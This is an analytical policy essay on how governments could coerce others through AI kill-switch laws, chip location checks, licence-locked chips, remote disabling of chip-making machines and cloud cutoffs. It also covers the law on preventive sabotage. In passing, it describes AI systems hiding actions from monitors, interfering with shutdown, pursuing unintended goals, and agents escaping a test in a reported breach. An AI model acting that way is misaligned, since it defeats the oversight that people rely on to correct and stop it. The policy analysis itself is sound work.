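Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) cites a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its models. The government appears to have gained from this, and the sequence resembles successful compellence, because the company lost access to its market, made a commitment and then regained access. But the commitment concerned AI safety and security, and Anthropic might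 have made it anyway. Leicht thinks the episode will influence other companies, because none will now risk releasing a leading model without consulting the government.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems, cut off users or shut the technology down. If a "covered incident" occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

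The power would cover a system only if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and only if the company offered it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary could change these definitions by issuing new rules.

Supporters present the bill as a safeguard against catastrophe, but a covered incident need not be catastrophic. Any of these would qualify if it happened outside structured testing:

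- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct its makers or operators did not intend.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the condition about deaths and economic damage requires harm. A coding assistant that concealed a mistake from its monitor might qualify, but the Secretary's response would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

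The range of responses is also broad, and includes suspending users whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or the system's terms of service. Suppose a widely used model hides an action from its monitor, and the Secretary wants to put pressure on a foreign bank that uses the same model, or on the bank's government. The Secretary could claim that the bank was likely to break the terms of service and order the AI company to suspend the bank's account.

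Such an order should fail in court if it had nothing to do with the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Penalties for disobeying could reach $20 million a day, so a company that only just met the revenue threshold could lose a year's qualifying revenue in 25 days. A company might give in to a private threat long before a judge saw the case.

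Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He mainly fears that companies would do the minimum the government required instead of competing on safety, so his objection supports the worry about coercion only indirectly, and the bill's own wording is stronger evidence for it.

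The bill also has protections that a secret sabotage force would lack. The company would have to notify affected users where practicable, and the Secretary would have to send Congress a report explaining the order. An official could still misuse the power, but others would learn of it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the government had blocked Anthropic's models with export controls a month before the bill appeared. Rejecting the bill would therefore not remove the government's ability to stop them. The bill could restrain officials if they used it instead of export controls, because they would need an incident and a report to Congress. But it would leave the export controls in place, and an official could choose whichever power had fewer conditions.

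The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. The attack began in a structured test, and the model mainly responsible was used only inside OpenAI. The published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, which may explain why the bill fits the case poorly. A court might decide that the test ended when the agents escaped, but it would still have to find that the bill covered a model OpenAI did not offer to anyone else.

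Lieu has said that the bill would not affect open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. A shutdown order to the developer would not stop copies that others had already downloaded. To stop those, a government would need some control over the machines that run them.

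## Remote shut-off through chips, machines and cloud services

A company can sometimes stop a machine long after selling it. In 2022, as CNN reported, Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of farm equipment from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol. Some of it went about 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start it because somebody had locked it remotely.

AI projects need chips, machines to make the chips, and often another company's cloud service or model. A supplier that can stop or withdraw one of these has a remote off-switch it can use without breaking into anything. Location checks can't stop a chip, but they belong with these mechanisms because they would show whoever holds the off-switch where the targets are.

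| Mechanism | Does it exist? | Who would hold the key | What happens when the holder acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Yes, as Nvidia software | The customer and Nvidia, who report to US auditors | Nothing stops, but the holder may learn that a chip has moved |
| Chip that needs a renewed licence | For AI chips, only as a proposal | Whoever signs the licences | The chip stops when its current licence runs out |
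| Remote control of chip-making machines | Reportedly, on ASML's most advanced machines | ASML, and governments that can give it orders | The machine stops, or gradually fails without maintenance |
| Withdrawal of cloud or model access | Yes, and companies have done it | The provider, and governments that can give it orders | Users soon lose access |

### Why hubs give leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against everyone who depends on it. One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian organization that runs a messaging system through which banks arrange international payments.

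Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. It can watch what passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. A state can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks in 2012 to comply with EU law, reconnected many of them in 2016 after the nuclear agreement, and cut some off again in 2018 when American sanctions returned.

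AI depends on even fewer hubs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced chips, and Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI. A location check on Nvidia's chips would produce the panopticon effect, while the other three mechanisms would produce the chokepoint effect.

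The United States has authority over Nvidia and the largest cloud companies, and it can often reach foreign suppliers too. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the Match Act, a bill that would restrict sales of chip-making tools to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the administration would then have to apply the controls outside the United States.

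### Checking where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. As Tom's Hardware explains, Nvidia's software can estimate a chip's location from the delay in communication between the customer's system and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than

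100 × *t* kilometres

from the server. Suppose a company has permission to keep its chips in southern Malaysia, and the server is in Singapore. A reply within 3 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

The owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, so that another chip can't answer in its place. Cables bend and network equipment adds delays, so the measured location is only approximate. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China,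 but not two data centres in the same city.

Nvidia first offered its monitoring software as an option that customers would install themselves. It wrote that the software could read data from a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) but not change how the GPU worked. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of those Nvidia has sold. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. One obvious penalty would be refusing to sell them more chips.

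### Chips that stop without a licence

A chip could also work like a rented film that stops playing when the rental ends. Researchers at RAND described one version in 2024, known as offline licensing. A typical design would work as follows:

1. The maker gives each chip an identity and a way to recognize the licence issuer's digital signature.
2. The issuer signs a licence that allows that chip to run for a certain time or perform a certain number of calculations.
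3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
4. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until its owner supplies a new licence.

The issuer disables the chip by not issuing a new licence. An owner could block a command to stop by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but would still need a new licence to keep using it.

The length of the licence determines how fast the pressure builds. Suppose B has 90,000 such chips with 90-day licences, which expire evenly over time. If the issuer stops renewing them, B loses the use of 1,000 chips a day. After 30 days it has lost a third of them, and after 90 days it has none. A coercer could let the losses mount and resume renewals as soon as B gave in. Shorter licences would make the threat take effect faster, but they would also make a mistake by the issuer more damaging.

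The issuer could be Nvidia, a government or several governments together. It would have to protect the signing system extremely well, because a hacker who disabled the system could stop chips in many countries without entering any of their data centres, and one who stole the signing key could keep smuggled chips running.

China has accused Nvidia of already selling chips with an off-switch. In July 2025, shortly after the United States allowed sales of the H20 to resume, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company, PC Gamer reported. Nvidia had made the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about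 the alleged back door.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the accusation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and argued that such a switch would be dangerous even if well intended. His example was the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping its own means of reading them. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber compared a built-in off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Hassan Mujtaba, of the technology site Wccftech, quotes a later statement that no feature lets "Nvidia or a remote actor" disable a GPU.

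China has not published evidence that the H20 has an off-switch. Nvidia has a commercial reason to deny that it does, but also a strong reason not to build one secretly, because it could lose customers everywhere if one were discovered. Nvidia's denial is therefore more credible than China's accusation, though it covers only what the company's chips do now. A later software update could in principle add a lock if the chip's owner installed it.

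### Machines that make chips

There is better evidence of an off-switch on chip-making machines. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The capability reportedly applied to ASML's EUV machines, which cost around €200 million each, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it.

The apparent purpose is deterrence by denial, since China would gain less from capturing factories that did not work. But the machines belong to TSMC, so the Dutch or American government could also use the switch to coerce Taiwan, by telling ASML to stop a few machines until Taiwan agreed to a demand. Nothing in the 2024 reports suggests that either government has considered this, and carrying out the threat would badly hurt American companies, which also depend on TSMC's chips.

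ASML could also stop a machine more slowly, by refusing to maintain it. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion of Taiwan would leave the company's factories inoperable because they rely on foreign materials, spare parts and software. Remote control mainly lets suppliers exploit this dependence faster.

American officials may soon gain more influence over the maintenance of chipmaking tools in China. An earlier version of the Match Act would have banned companies like ASML from servicing restricted tools already in use there. Eastland reports that the later version would let them service the tools with American permission. This softens the bill but may make it more useful for coercion, because a total ban would leave the government little more to threaten, whereas it could demand something in return for permits.

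Stopping these machines would prevent an AI data centre from expanding, but the centre would keep running on the chips it already had, and the effect might take many months to appear. This kind of off-switch is therefore poorly suited to interrupting an intelligence recursion, though better suited to pressuring a whole economy.

### Cloud services and AI models

A cloud company can stop a training run on its own computers by closing the customer's account. This is the off-switch closest to the narrow form of MAIM, because it disables a particular project and needs no change to the chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule that, according to Eastland, is a first step towards keeping Chinese firms off foreign clusters that could train advanced models. Closing an account can't stop a project that owns its data centre, as the leading American and Chinese projects often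 do.

A government's influence over a cloud provider can extend beyond its own borders, as the case of Nayara Energy shows. Nayara runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and Russia's Rosneft owns nearly half of the company. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft, an American company, suspended Nayara's email and office services, although neither India nor the United States had joined the sanctions. Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to intervene and moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

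The suspension interrupted Nayara's office work but did not shut down its refinery. It produced no known concession from Rosneft, Russia or India, and Microsoft seems to have been complying with sanctions rather than seeking a concession. The case is good evidence that one government's sanctions can interrupt a service in a country that rejects them, but weak evidence that the interruption makes anyone give in.

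An American order limiting foreign access led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The order barred even the company's own non-citizen employees from using the models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

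American customers lost access under an order aimed at foreigners, apparently because Anthropic could not quickly separate the two groups. A supplier's ability to cut off chosen customers therefore helps only if its account records distinguish the customers the order covers. But the government was able to reverse the order 18 days later, and no one had to rebuild a damaged network.

### Off-switches compared with cyberattacks

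Off-switches avoid several of the difficulties that make cyberattacks weak instruments of coercion.

| | Cyberattack through a secret flaw | Remote off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrating it** | The victim may learn what to repair. | The supplier can stop one chip or account for an hour and still be able to stop the rest. |
| **Repeating it** | The attacker needs another flaw after a repair. | The supplier can use the same method again. |
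| **Reversing it** | Damage may last after the attack ends. | The supplier can usually restore the service. |
| **Aiming it** | Code can spread to other victims. | The supplier can choose a customer or chip, unless a broad order prevents this. |
| **Escaping it** | The victim repairs its systems, sometimes within days. | The victim finds another supplier, which may take days or years. |

A supplier also finds it easier to prove that it can carry out its threat. But the victim still has to believe that conceding will help, and a victim has little reason to believe this if the supplier has cut off other customers after they complied.

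The last row of the table sets a limit on the harm. Let *d* be what the victim loses each day without the service, *T* the number of days it needs to find a replacement, and *s* the cost of switching. Its total loss is at most

*d* × *T* + *s*.

Suppose a company would lose $1 million a day without either its email service or its AI chips. If it can replace the email service in five days for $1 million, it loses at most $6 million. If it needs two years and $200 million to replace the chips, it loses up to $930 million. A threat to withdraw the chips could therefore extract far more, although the daily loss is the same.

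The supplier also loses this leverage by using it, but more slowly than a hacker loses the use of a flaw. If the first threat leads the company to prepare another source of chips, so that it could switch in 100 days instead of two years, the maximum falls to $300 million. Other customers who hear about the threat may do the same. So a supplier can repeat a small demonstration many times but may get only one chance to make a large demand.

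Off-switches are an awkward tool for MAIM because China, the rival that American planners worry about most, has the motive and the money to replace American suppliers. Countries such as Brazil or Malaysia are less likely to build superintelligence and more likely to depend on American chips and cloud services for many years. An off-switch built to stop China's AI projects might therefore give the United States more leverage over these countries than over China.

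China has hubs of its own. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. China refines most of the world's supply. Three weeks later it agreed to suspend the controls for a year, and the United States agreed to lower some tariffs and suspend a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The two governments were bargaining over several disputes, so nobody can say how much the rare-earth controls contributed to the US concessions. But the episode is stronger evidence of coercion between major powers than most of the cyber operations in the Cato Institute's study, few of which were followed by concessions.

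### The argument over the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling to China, would make the United States the first country to require location checks on exported AI chips. By early December 2026 it was not yet law, but Eastland reported that the last congressional leader whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

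Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need about 10 full-time employees for the extra work, or $12 million through 2031.

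In June, Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a chip security requirement to the defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on data-centre AI chips sent abroad. Inspections, regular declarations by a trusted company or a check based on signal delay could all qualify. The final wording may differ.

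Supporters say that checking a chip's location cannot stop it from working, and Huizenga's text states that the Act does not direct the Secretary to require a "kill switch", restrict where a chip works or demand changes to hardware. Supporters also think tracking could increase trade. According to the original bill, US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), better detection of smuggling would allow looser controls and larger shipments to American partners.

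The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster had nothing from them in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence 17 days later makes his account more believable.

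The more serious objection is that officials could extend a location check until it became an off-switch. A press report on Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* noted that the 2025 bill left room for one. Three parts of Huizenga's text give this worry some basis:

- A clause that does not *direct* the Secretary to require an off-switch is weaker than one that forbids it. The text also leaves the Secretary's other export powers intact.
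- The Secretary would study improvements each year for several years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and could then make some of them compulsory.
- Requirements could differ by region and by company, in light of "foreign policy objectives" as well as the risk of smuggling.

The last of these matters most for coercion, because a Secretary could impose burdensome checks on one country's data centres and offer to relax them in return for support on an unrelated issue. The Secretary could also record each exported chip's location and user, which would show how heavily each country depended on American hardware.

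The evidence on whether such measures grow is mixed. Nvidia's tool went from optional to compulsory for some customers in about a year, but the Act became narrower because Congress added the language about off-switches after the first version. A plain ban on remote disabling would address most of the critics' concern, and supporters who want only to detect smuggling would lose little.

### Whether buyers have moved

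Critics also warn that foreign buyers will turn to suppliers that do not track them. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) compares AI chips to satellites. The United States put commercial satellites under its arms-export rules, known as ITAR, in 1999. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space then advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets. Some buyers clearly wanted to avoid American controls, but doing so was difficult. Thales Alenia abandoned the product line in 2013 after learning that an American supplier had sold it controlled parts.

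Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, also gives figures for shipments by Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, but cites no source. Nvidia's losses in China are easier to establish. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country and has stopped selling the H200, the best chip it could legally ship there. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

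Fear of an off-switch may have contributed to these losses. After summoning Nvidia, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. But the United States had banned exports of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, and China wanted to build up its own chip industry anyway. It is impossible to tell from the sales figures how much each of these causes contributed.

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, down from about 36% in 2024, when the reports about remote disabling appeared. The decline is weak evidence that Chinese buyers reacted to the reports, which concerned EUV machines that ASML has never been able to sell to China. Chinese factories had also bought unusually large numbers of older machines in 2023 and 2024, before stricter controls arrived.

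Office software offers clearer examples because alternatives are easy to find. Nayara found a new email provider within days. The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court. In October 2025, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

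No company sells AI chips with a licence lock, so nobody can yet observe how buyers respond to them. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds is also too recent to have changed many purchases. Some neoclouds might accept tracking if the United States allowed them more chips in return, which would make them even more dependent on American suppliers.

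## What would constrain the holder

A country that keeps buying American chips trusts future American officials not to turn a location check into an off-switch for use in a trade dispute. Law, official procedures, the design of the weapons and other states' ability to retaliate each give it some reason for that trust. But a constraint would have to prevent the holder both from choosing a new target and from making a new demand of an existing target, and few constraints do both.

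### Whether preventive sabotage is lawful

The UN Charter bans states from using or threatening force against each other. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) describes two exceptions: the Security Council can authorize force, and a state can defend itself against an armed attack if its response is necessary and proportionate. A state that claims self-defence must also justify itself to the Council. The ban is also part of customary law (rules that grow out of what states generally do and accept as binding), so it binds every state.

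Firing a missile at a data centre is obviously a use of force, but whether a cyberattack is one depends on its effects. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack. Tampering that only wastes a training run, without breaking machines as Stuxnet did, may not count as force at all.

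Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so to use force against a rival's project, A would have to claim *anticipatory* self-defence, against an attack that has not happened yet. Lawyers who accept this idea mostly confine it to imminent attacks. In its coverage of the 2026 American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Middle East Eye explains that imminence requires clear evidence that the other state intends to strike, and little time left to stop it. D'Alessandra poses a similar test in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, asking whether Iran was assembling a nuclear weapon at that moment, which might have justified acting in the "last window".

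MAIM's proponents could argue that an intelligence recursion is also a last window, since a state that waits until its rival has superintelligence may never get another chance. This argument addresses timing but not intent, because B may start a recursion to cure diseases or make money, with no plan to attack anyone. If A fears that B will lose control of its AI, there is no attacker yet for A to defend itself against. Under present law, then, A could hardly justify a forcible attack on an AI project without evidence that B meant to use the result against A soon.

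A different body of law applies once two states are fighting. They may attack military objectives, and a data centre can be one. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must treat a data centre as civilian unless the information it has at the time shows that the facility contributes effectively to military action or is intended to. If soldiers and hospitals share the machines, the attacker must also weigh the harm to civilians and look for less damaging methods. This duty becomes stricter as more civilians depend on the site, but a coercer also gains more leverage from threatening it. The law therefore best protects the data centres that are most useful for coercion, provided that the attacker assesses them honestly.

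### The rule against coercive intervention

For acts that fall short of force, the main rule is that states must not use coercion to intervene in one another's affairs. The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, from 1986. Some of the facts resemble sabotage of infrastructure. The American president authorized a government agency to lay mines in Nicaraguan ports, and people it paid did so in early 1984, without any public warning to shipping. The explosions injured people and damaged property, and marine insurance rates rose. The United States also financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force.

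By 12 votes to 3, the Court found that the United States had broken the bans on force and on intervention, and rejected its claim to be acting in collective self-defence. The judgment made coercion the essence of unlawful intervention. A state breaks the rule if it coerces another state over a choice that the other state is entitled to make freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy.

If A threatens to hack a data centre to make B drop a tariff or change its alliances, A probably breaks this rule. But B is also free at present to choose whether to build advanced AI, so threatening B over a recursion would probably break the rule too. The law can't distinguish MAIM's original demand from a changed one until states agree by treaty to ban building superintelligence. Secret sabotage with no demand attached is harder to classify, because lawyers disagree about whether A has coerced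 B if B never learns that it had a choice.

The Court was more lenient about economic pressure. It did not find that the United States broke the customary rule on intervention by cutting aid to and trade with Nicaragua, although the trade embargo did violate a friendship treaty between the two countries. A government that orders its companies to stop selling chips or cloud services is therefore on firmer legal ground than one that sends a computer worm. An off-switch inside a chip that the customer already owns falls somewhere between the two, and no international court has ruled on such a switch.

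A state may sometimes break its obligations in response to another state's breach. Chatham House (2024) explains that such *countermeasures* are meant to make the other state stop the breach or repair it, not to punish it. They must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", according to the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* (a rule on state responsibility, unrelated to the Charter's Article 51 on self-defence). The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) also bar countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force, or that set aside fundamental human rights.

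Under these conditions, if B broke a trade agreement and cost A's steelmakers $1 billion a year, A might suspend trade concessions of about the same value, but it could not disable a data centre that B's hospitals relied on. A also could not use countermeasures to stop a recursion, since B would have breached no obligation. Its best remaining argument might be *necessity*, which the United Nations articles allow when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. It can't excuse force, and it fails if the act seriously damages an essential interest of the victim. Necessity might excuse quietly delaying one training run, but it would hardly excuse ruining a national AI programme.

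The rule against intervention has not reliably restrained great powers. The United States declined to take part in the last stage of the Nicaragua case, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid compensation. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, under a new government. The United States, China and Russia can all veto enforcement against themselves, so the states most likely to hold a sabotage force are also the hardest to punish for misusing it. A breach still gives the victim the right to take countermeasures.

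### Whether a permission would widen

Hendrycks and Khoja think that once governments understand the danger, they will have little difficulty justifying sabotage at home or abroad. *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty would put that justification in writing. It invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and claims that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act first. Like the draft by Scher and colleagues, it forbids members to use an attack as a pretext for other aims.

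States that joined a treaty could agree not to treat attacks on AI projects as aggression. They could not waive the rights of non-members, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The legal case for attacking a non-member would therefore depend on a broader reading of self-defence, which other governments could also use. If a state may bomb a laboratory because of what its owner might be able to do in two years, the same reasoning could justify bombing a missile-defence programme, or a factory that makes chips for one.

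Iran shows how a campaign against one dangerous technology can grow. ANU Reporter called the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 illegal and a troubling precedent. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening attack. D'Alessandra sorts the American government's shifting explanations into three groups. Two of them, protecting Iranian protesters and changing the regime, have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and the third is self-defence.

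Lawyers disagree about the legality of the campaign against Iran. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends it. Milanovic, an international lawyer quoted by Middle East Eye, sees no imminent Iranian attack even under the broadest definition of imminence, and two Australian scholars quoted by The Times of Israel write that "Preventive war has no legal basis under international law." If these critics are right, the United States widened its campaign without having a legal permission that it could interpret broadly. Refusing to permit preventive sabotage would then be a weak safeguard, because a government that wants to go further may do so anyway.

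Written permissions can widen too. In 2001 Congress authorized force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September and those who harboured them. In 2016 the Obama administration applied that authorization to al-Shabaab, a Somali group that formed years after the attacks. Congress had not named an enemy or set an end date, which left presidents to decide who was covered.

If an AI treaty permitted attacks on AI projects, that permission would probably widen less if it were tied to something outsiders can measure, such as an unregistered chip cluster above a certain size, than if it depended on the attacker's own sense of danger. But the measurable test would also permit attacks on clusters that threaten nobody.

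### Who has to approve an American attack

Domestic rules can bind a president who ignores international law, at least where the legislature and courts are independent. The United States has the best-documented rules, and China has published nothing comparable.

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012, and Edward Snowden leaked it the next year. The directive required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to American foreign policy. The head of the department that wanted to carry out the operation judged how likely such consequences were.

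PPD-20 set much tighter limits on who could approve an attack than on what the attack could be for. According to the directive, offensive operations could help "to advance U.S. national objectives around the world", and officials were to draw up a list of possible targets. A president could have used the same procedure to approve an attack on a rival's AI project, ports or banks.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) replaced it in 2018 and let the defence secretary approve many operations without asking the president each time. Its text remains classified, and the White House refused to show it to Congress for well over a year. The Biden administration reviewed the arrangement in 2022 and, according to press reports, kept most of the delegated authority.

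Delegation saves time, which matters if a recursion takes only months, but it can also leave the president uninformed. *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia's Power Grid* (2019), by David Sanger and Nicole Perlroth in the New York Times, reported that American hackers had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's electricity system. Two officials believed that President Trump had not heard about it in any detail, and others described a reluctance to tell him in case he cancelled the operation or mentioned it to foreign officials. Trump denied the story. If the story is right, the armed forces used a delegated power to prepare an attack on civilian infrastructure without the president knowing much about it.

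Congress learns about operations through two main channels, depending on who carries them out:

- The defence secretary must notify the armed services and defence spending committees in writing within 48 hours *after* a sensitive military cyber operation.
- For covert action, in which the government does not intend its role to be publicly apparent, the president must sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The intelligence committees normally hear about it beforehand. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight congressional leaders.

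A 2018 law classifies secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the covert action statute, so Cyber Command could sabotage a foreign laboratory without a presidential finding. The CIA would need a finding, although one finding can cover many operations. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that Trump had signed a broad finding in 2018 that let the CIA choose many cyber targets itself.

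Neither channel gives Congress a veto. Members who object can cut funding in a later budget, but they usually can't tell the public why. Officials could also change the demand under either channel. Lowering a tariff, for example, is an identifiable foreign policy objective, and officials could call it important to national security, as they often have in trade disputes.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 goes further on paper, requiring a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorizes them. D'Alessandra describes American law in this area as extremely permissive in practice, and both houses narrowly rejected attempts to restrain the 2026 war with Iran. The 60-day limit would be almost irrelevant to an act of sabotage, which may be over in an afternoon without any soldier leaving the country.

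The mining of Nicaragua's ports also tested the notice rules. Barry Goldwater, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, complained to the CIA's director in April 1984 that nobody had properly told him the president had approved it. In the Iran-Contra affair that followed, officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed money to the contras. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring written findings and forbidding presidents to approve a covert action retroactively. The rules therefore failed when officials wanted to avoid giving notice, but Congress strengthened them after the officials' actions were exposed.

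Secrecy removes most of the other checks. A victim that doesn't know who attacked it can't sue, and voters can't punish a decision they never hear about. The rules, like the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, also cover attacks but not threats. If an American envoy privately threatens a country's data centres to get a tariff lowered, the defence secretary has no attack to report within 48 hours, and won't have one later if the country gives in.

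### Limits built into the weapon

Most law on the use of force deals with the decision to fight and conduct during the fighting. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that this law neglects peacetime preparation. Engineers who build AI and cyber weapons make many design choices years before anyone uses the weapons, and those choices involve judgements about law and policy. For example, an engineer who writes a target restriction is deciding what counts as a legitimate target.

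Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin (2017) argue in *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons* that cyber weapons can avoid hitting the wrong people, contrary to common belief. They consider a weapon discriminating if the attacker can direct it at chosen targets and it does little harm to anything else. Both conditions depend on good intelligence about the target, because programming a weapon to check for a particular machine is useless if the attacker is wrong about which machine the victim has.

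An attacker can make a cyberweapon harder to copy by encrypting the harmful part so that it unlocks only on a computer with the target's exact configuration. Gauss, a spying program that Kaspersky Lab found in 2012, had a section encrypted this way, and Kaspersky's researchers could not work out what it was for. Similar encryption would have made Stuxnet harder to study and imitate.

These measures help against accidents and theft, but they don't constrain the weapon's owner. A's programmers have the original code and can replace "act only on this data centre" with the description of a port. They would still have to study the port, but changing the restriction might take only minutes. With an AI agent, A might only need to edit an instruction.

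American nuclear weapons have long had coded locks that keep their crews, though not the president, from using them without authorization. A government could put a similar lock on a sabotage weapon so that it would run only against targets on a list signed by a second agency. This would make it harder for a rogue team or a runaway agent to choose its own target. But the lock would help only as long as the second agency was willing to refuse, and a president who controlled both agencies could have a new list signed. A determined team might also rebuild the weapon without the lock.

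### Disclosing flaws

A government can also limit its own arsenal by telling manufacturers about the flaws it finds. American agencies decide this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in November 2017. The steps are roughly these:

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the manufacturer submits it to a review board made up of intelligence, military, law enforcement and civilian departments.
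2. The board weighs the danger to people who use the product against the flaw's value for spying, policing or attack. It also considers the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries.
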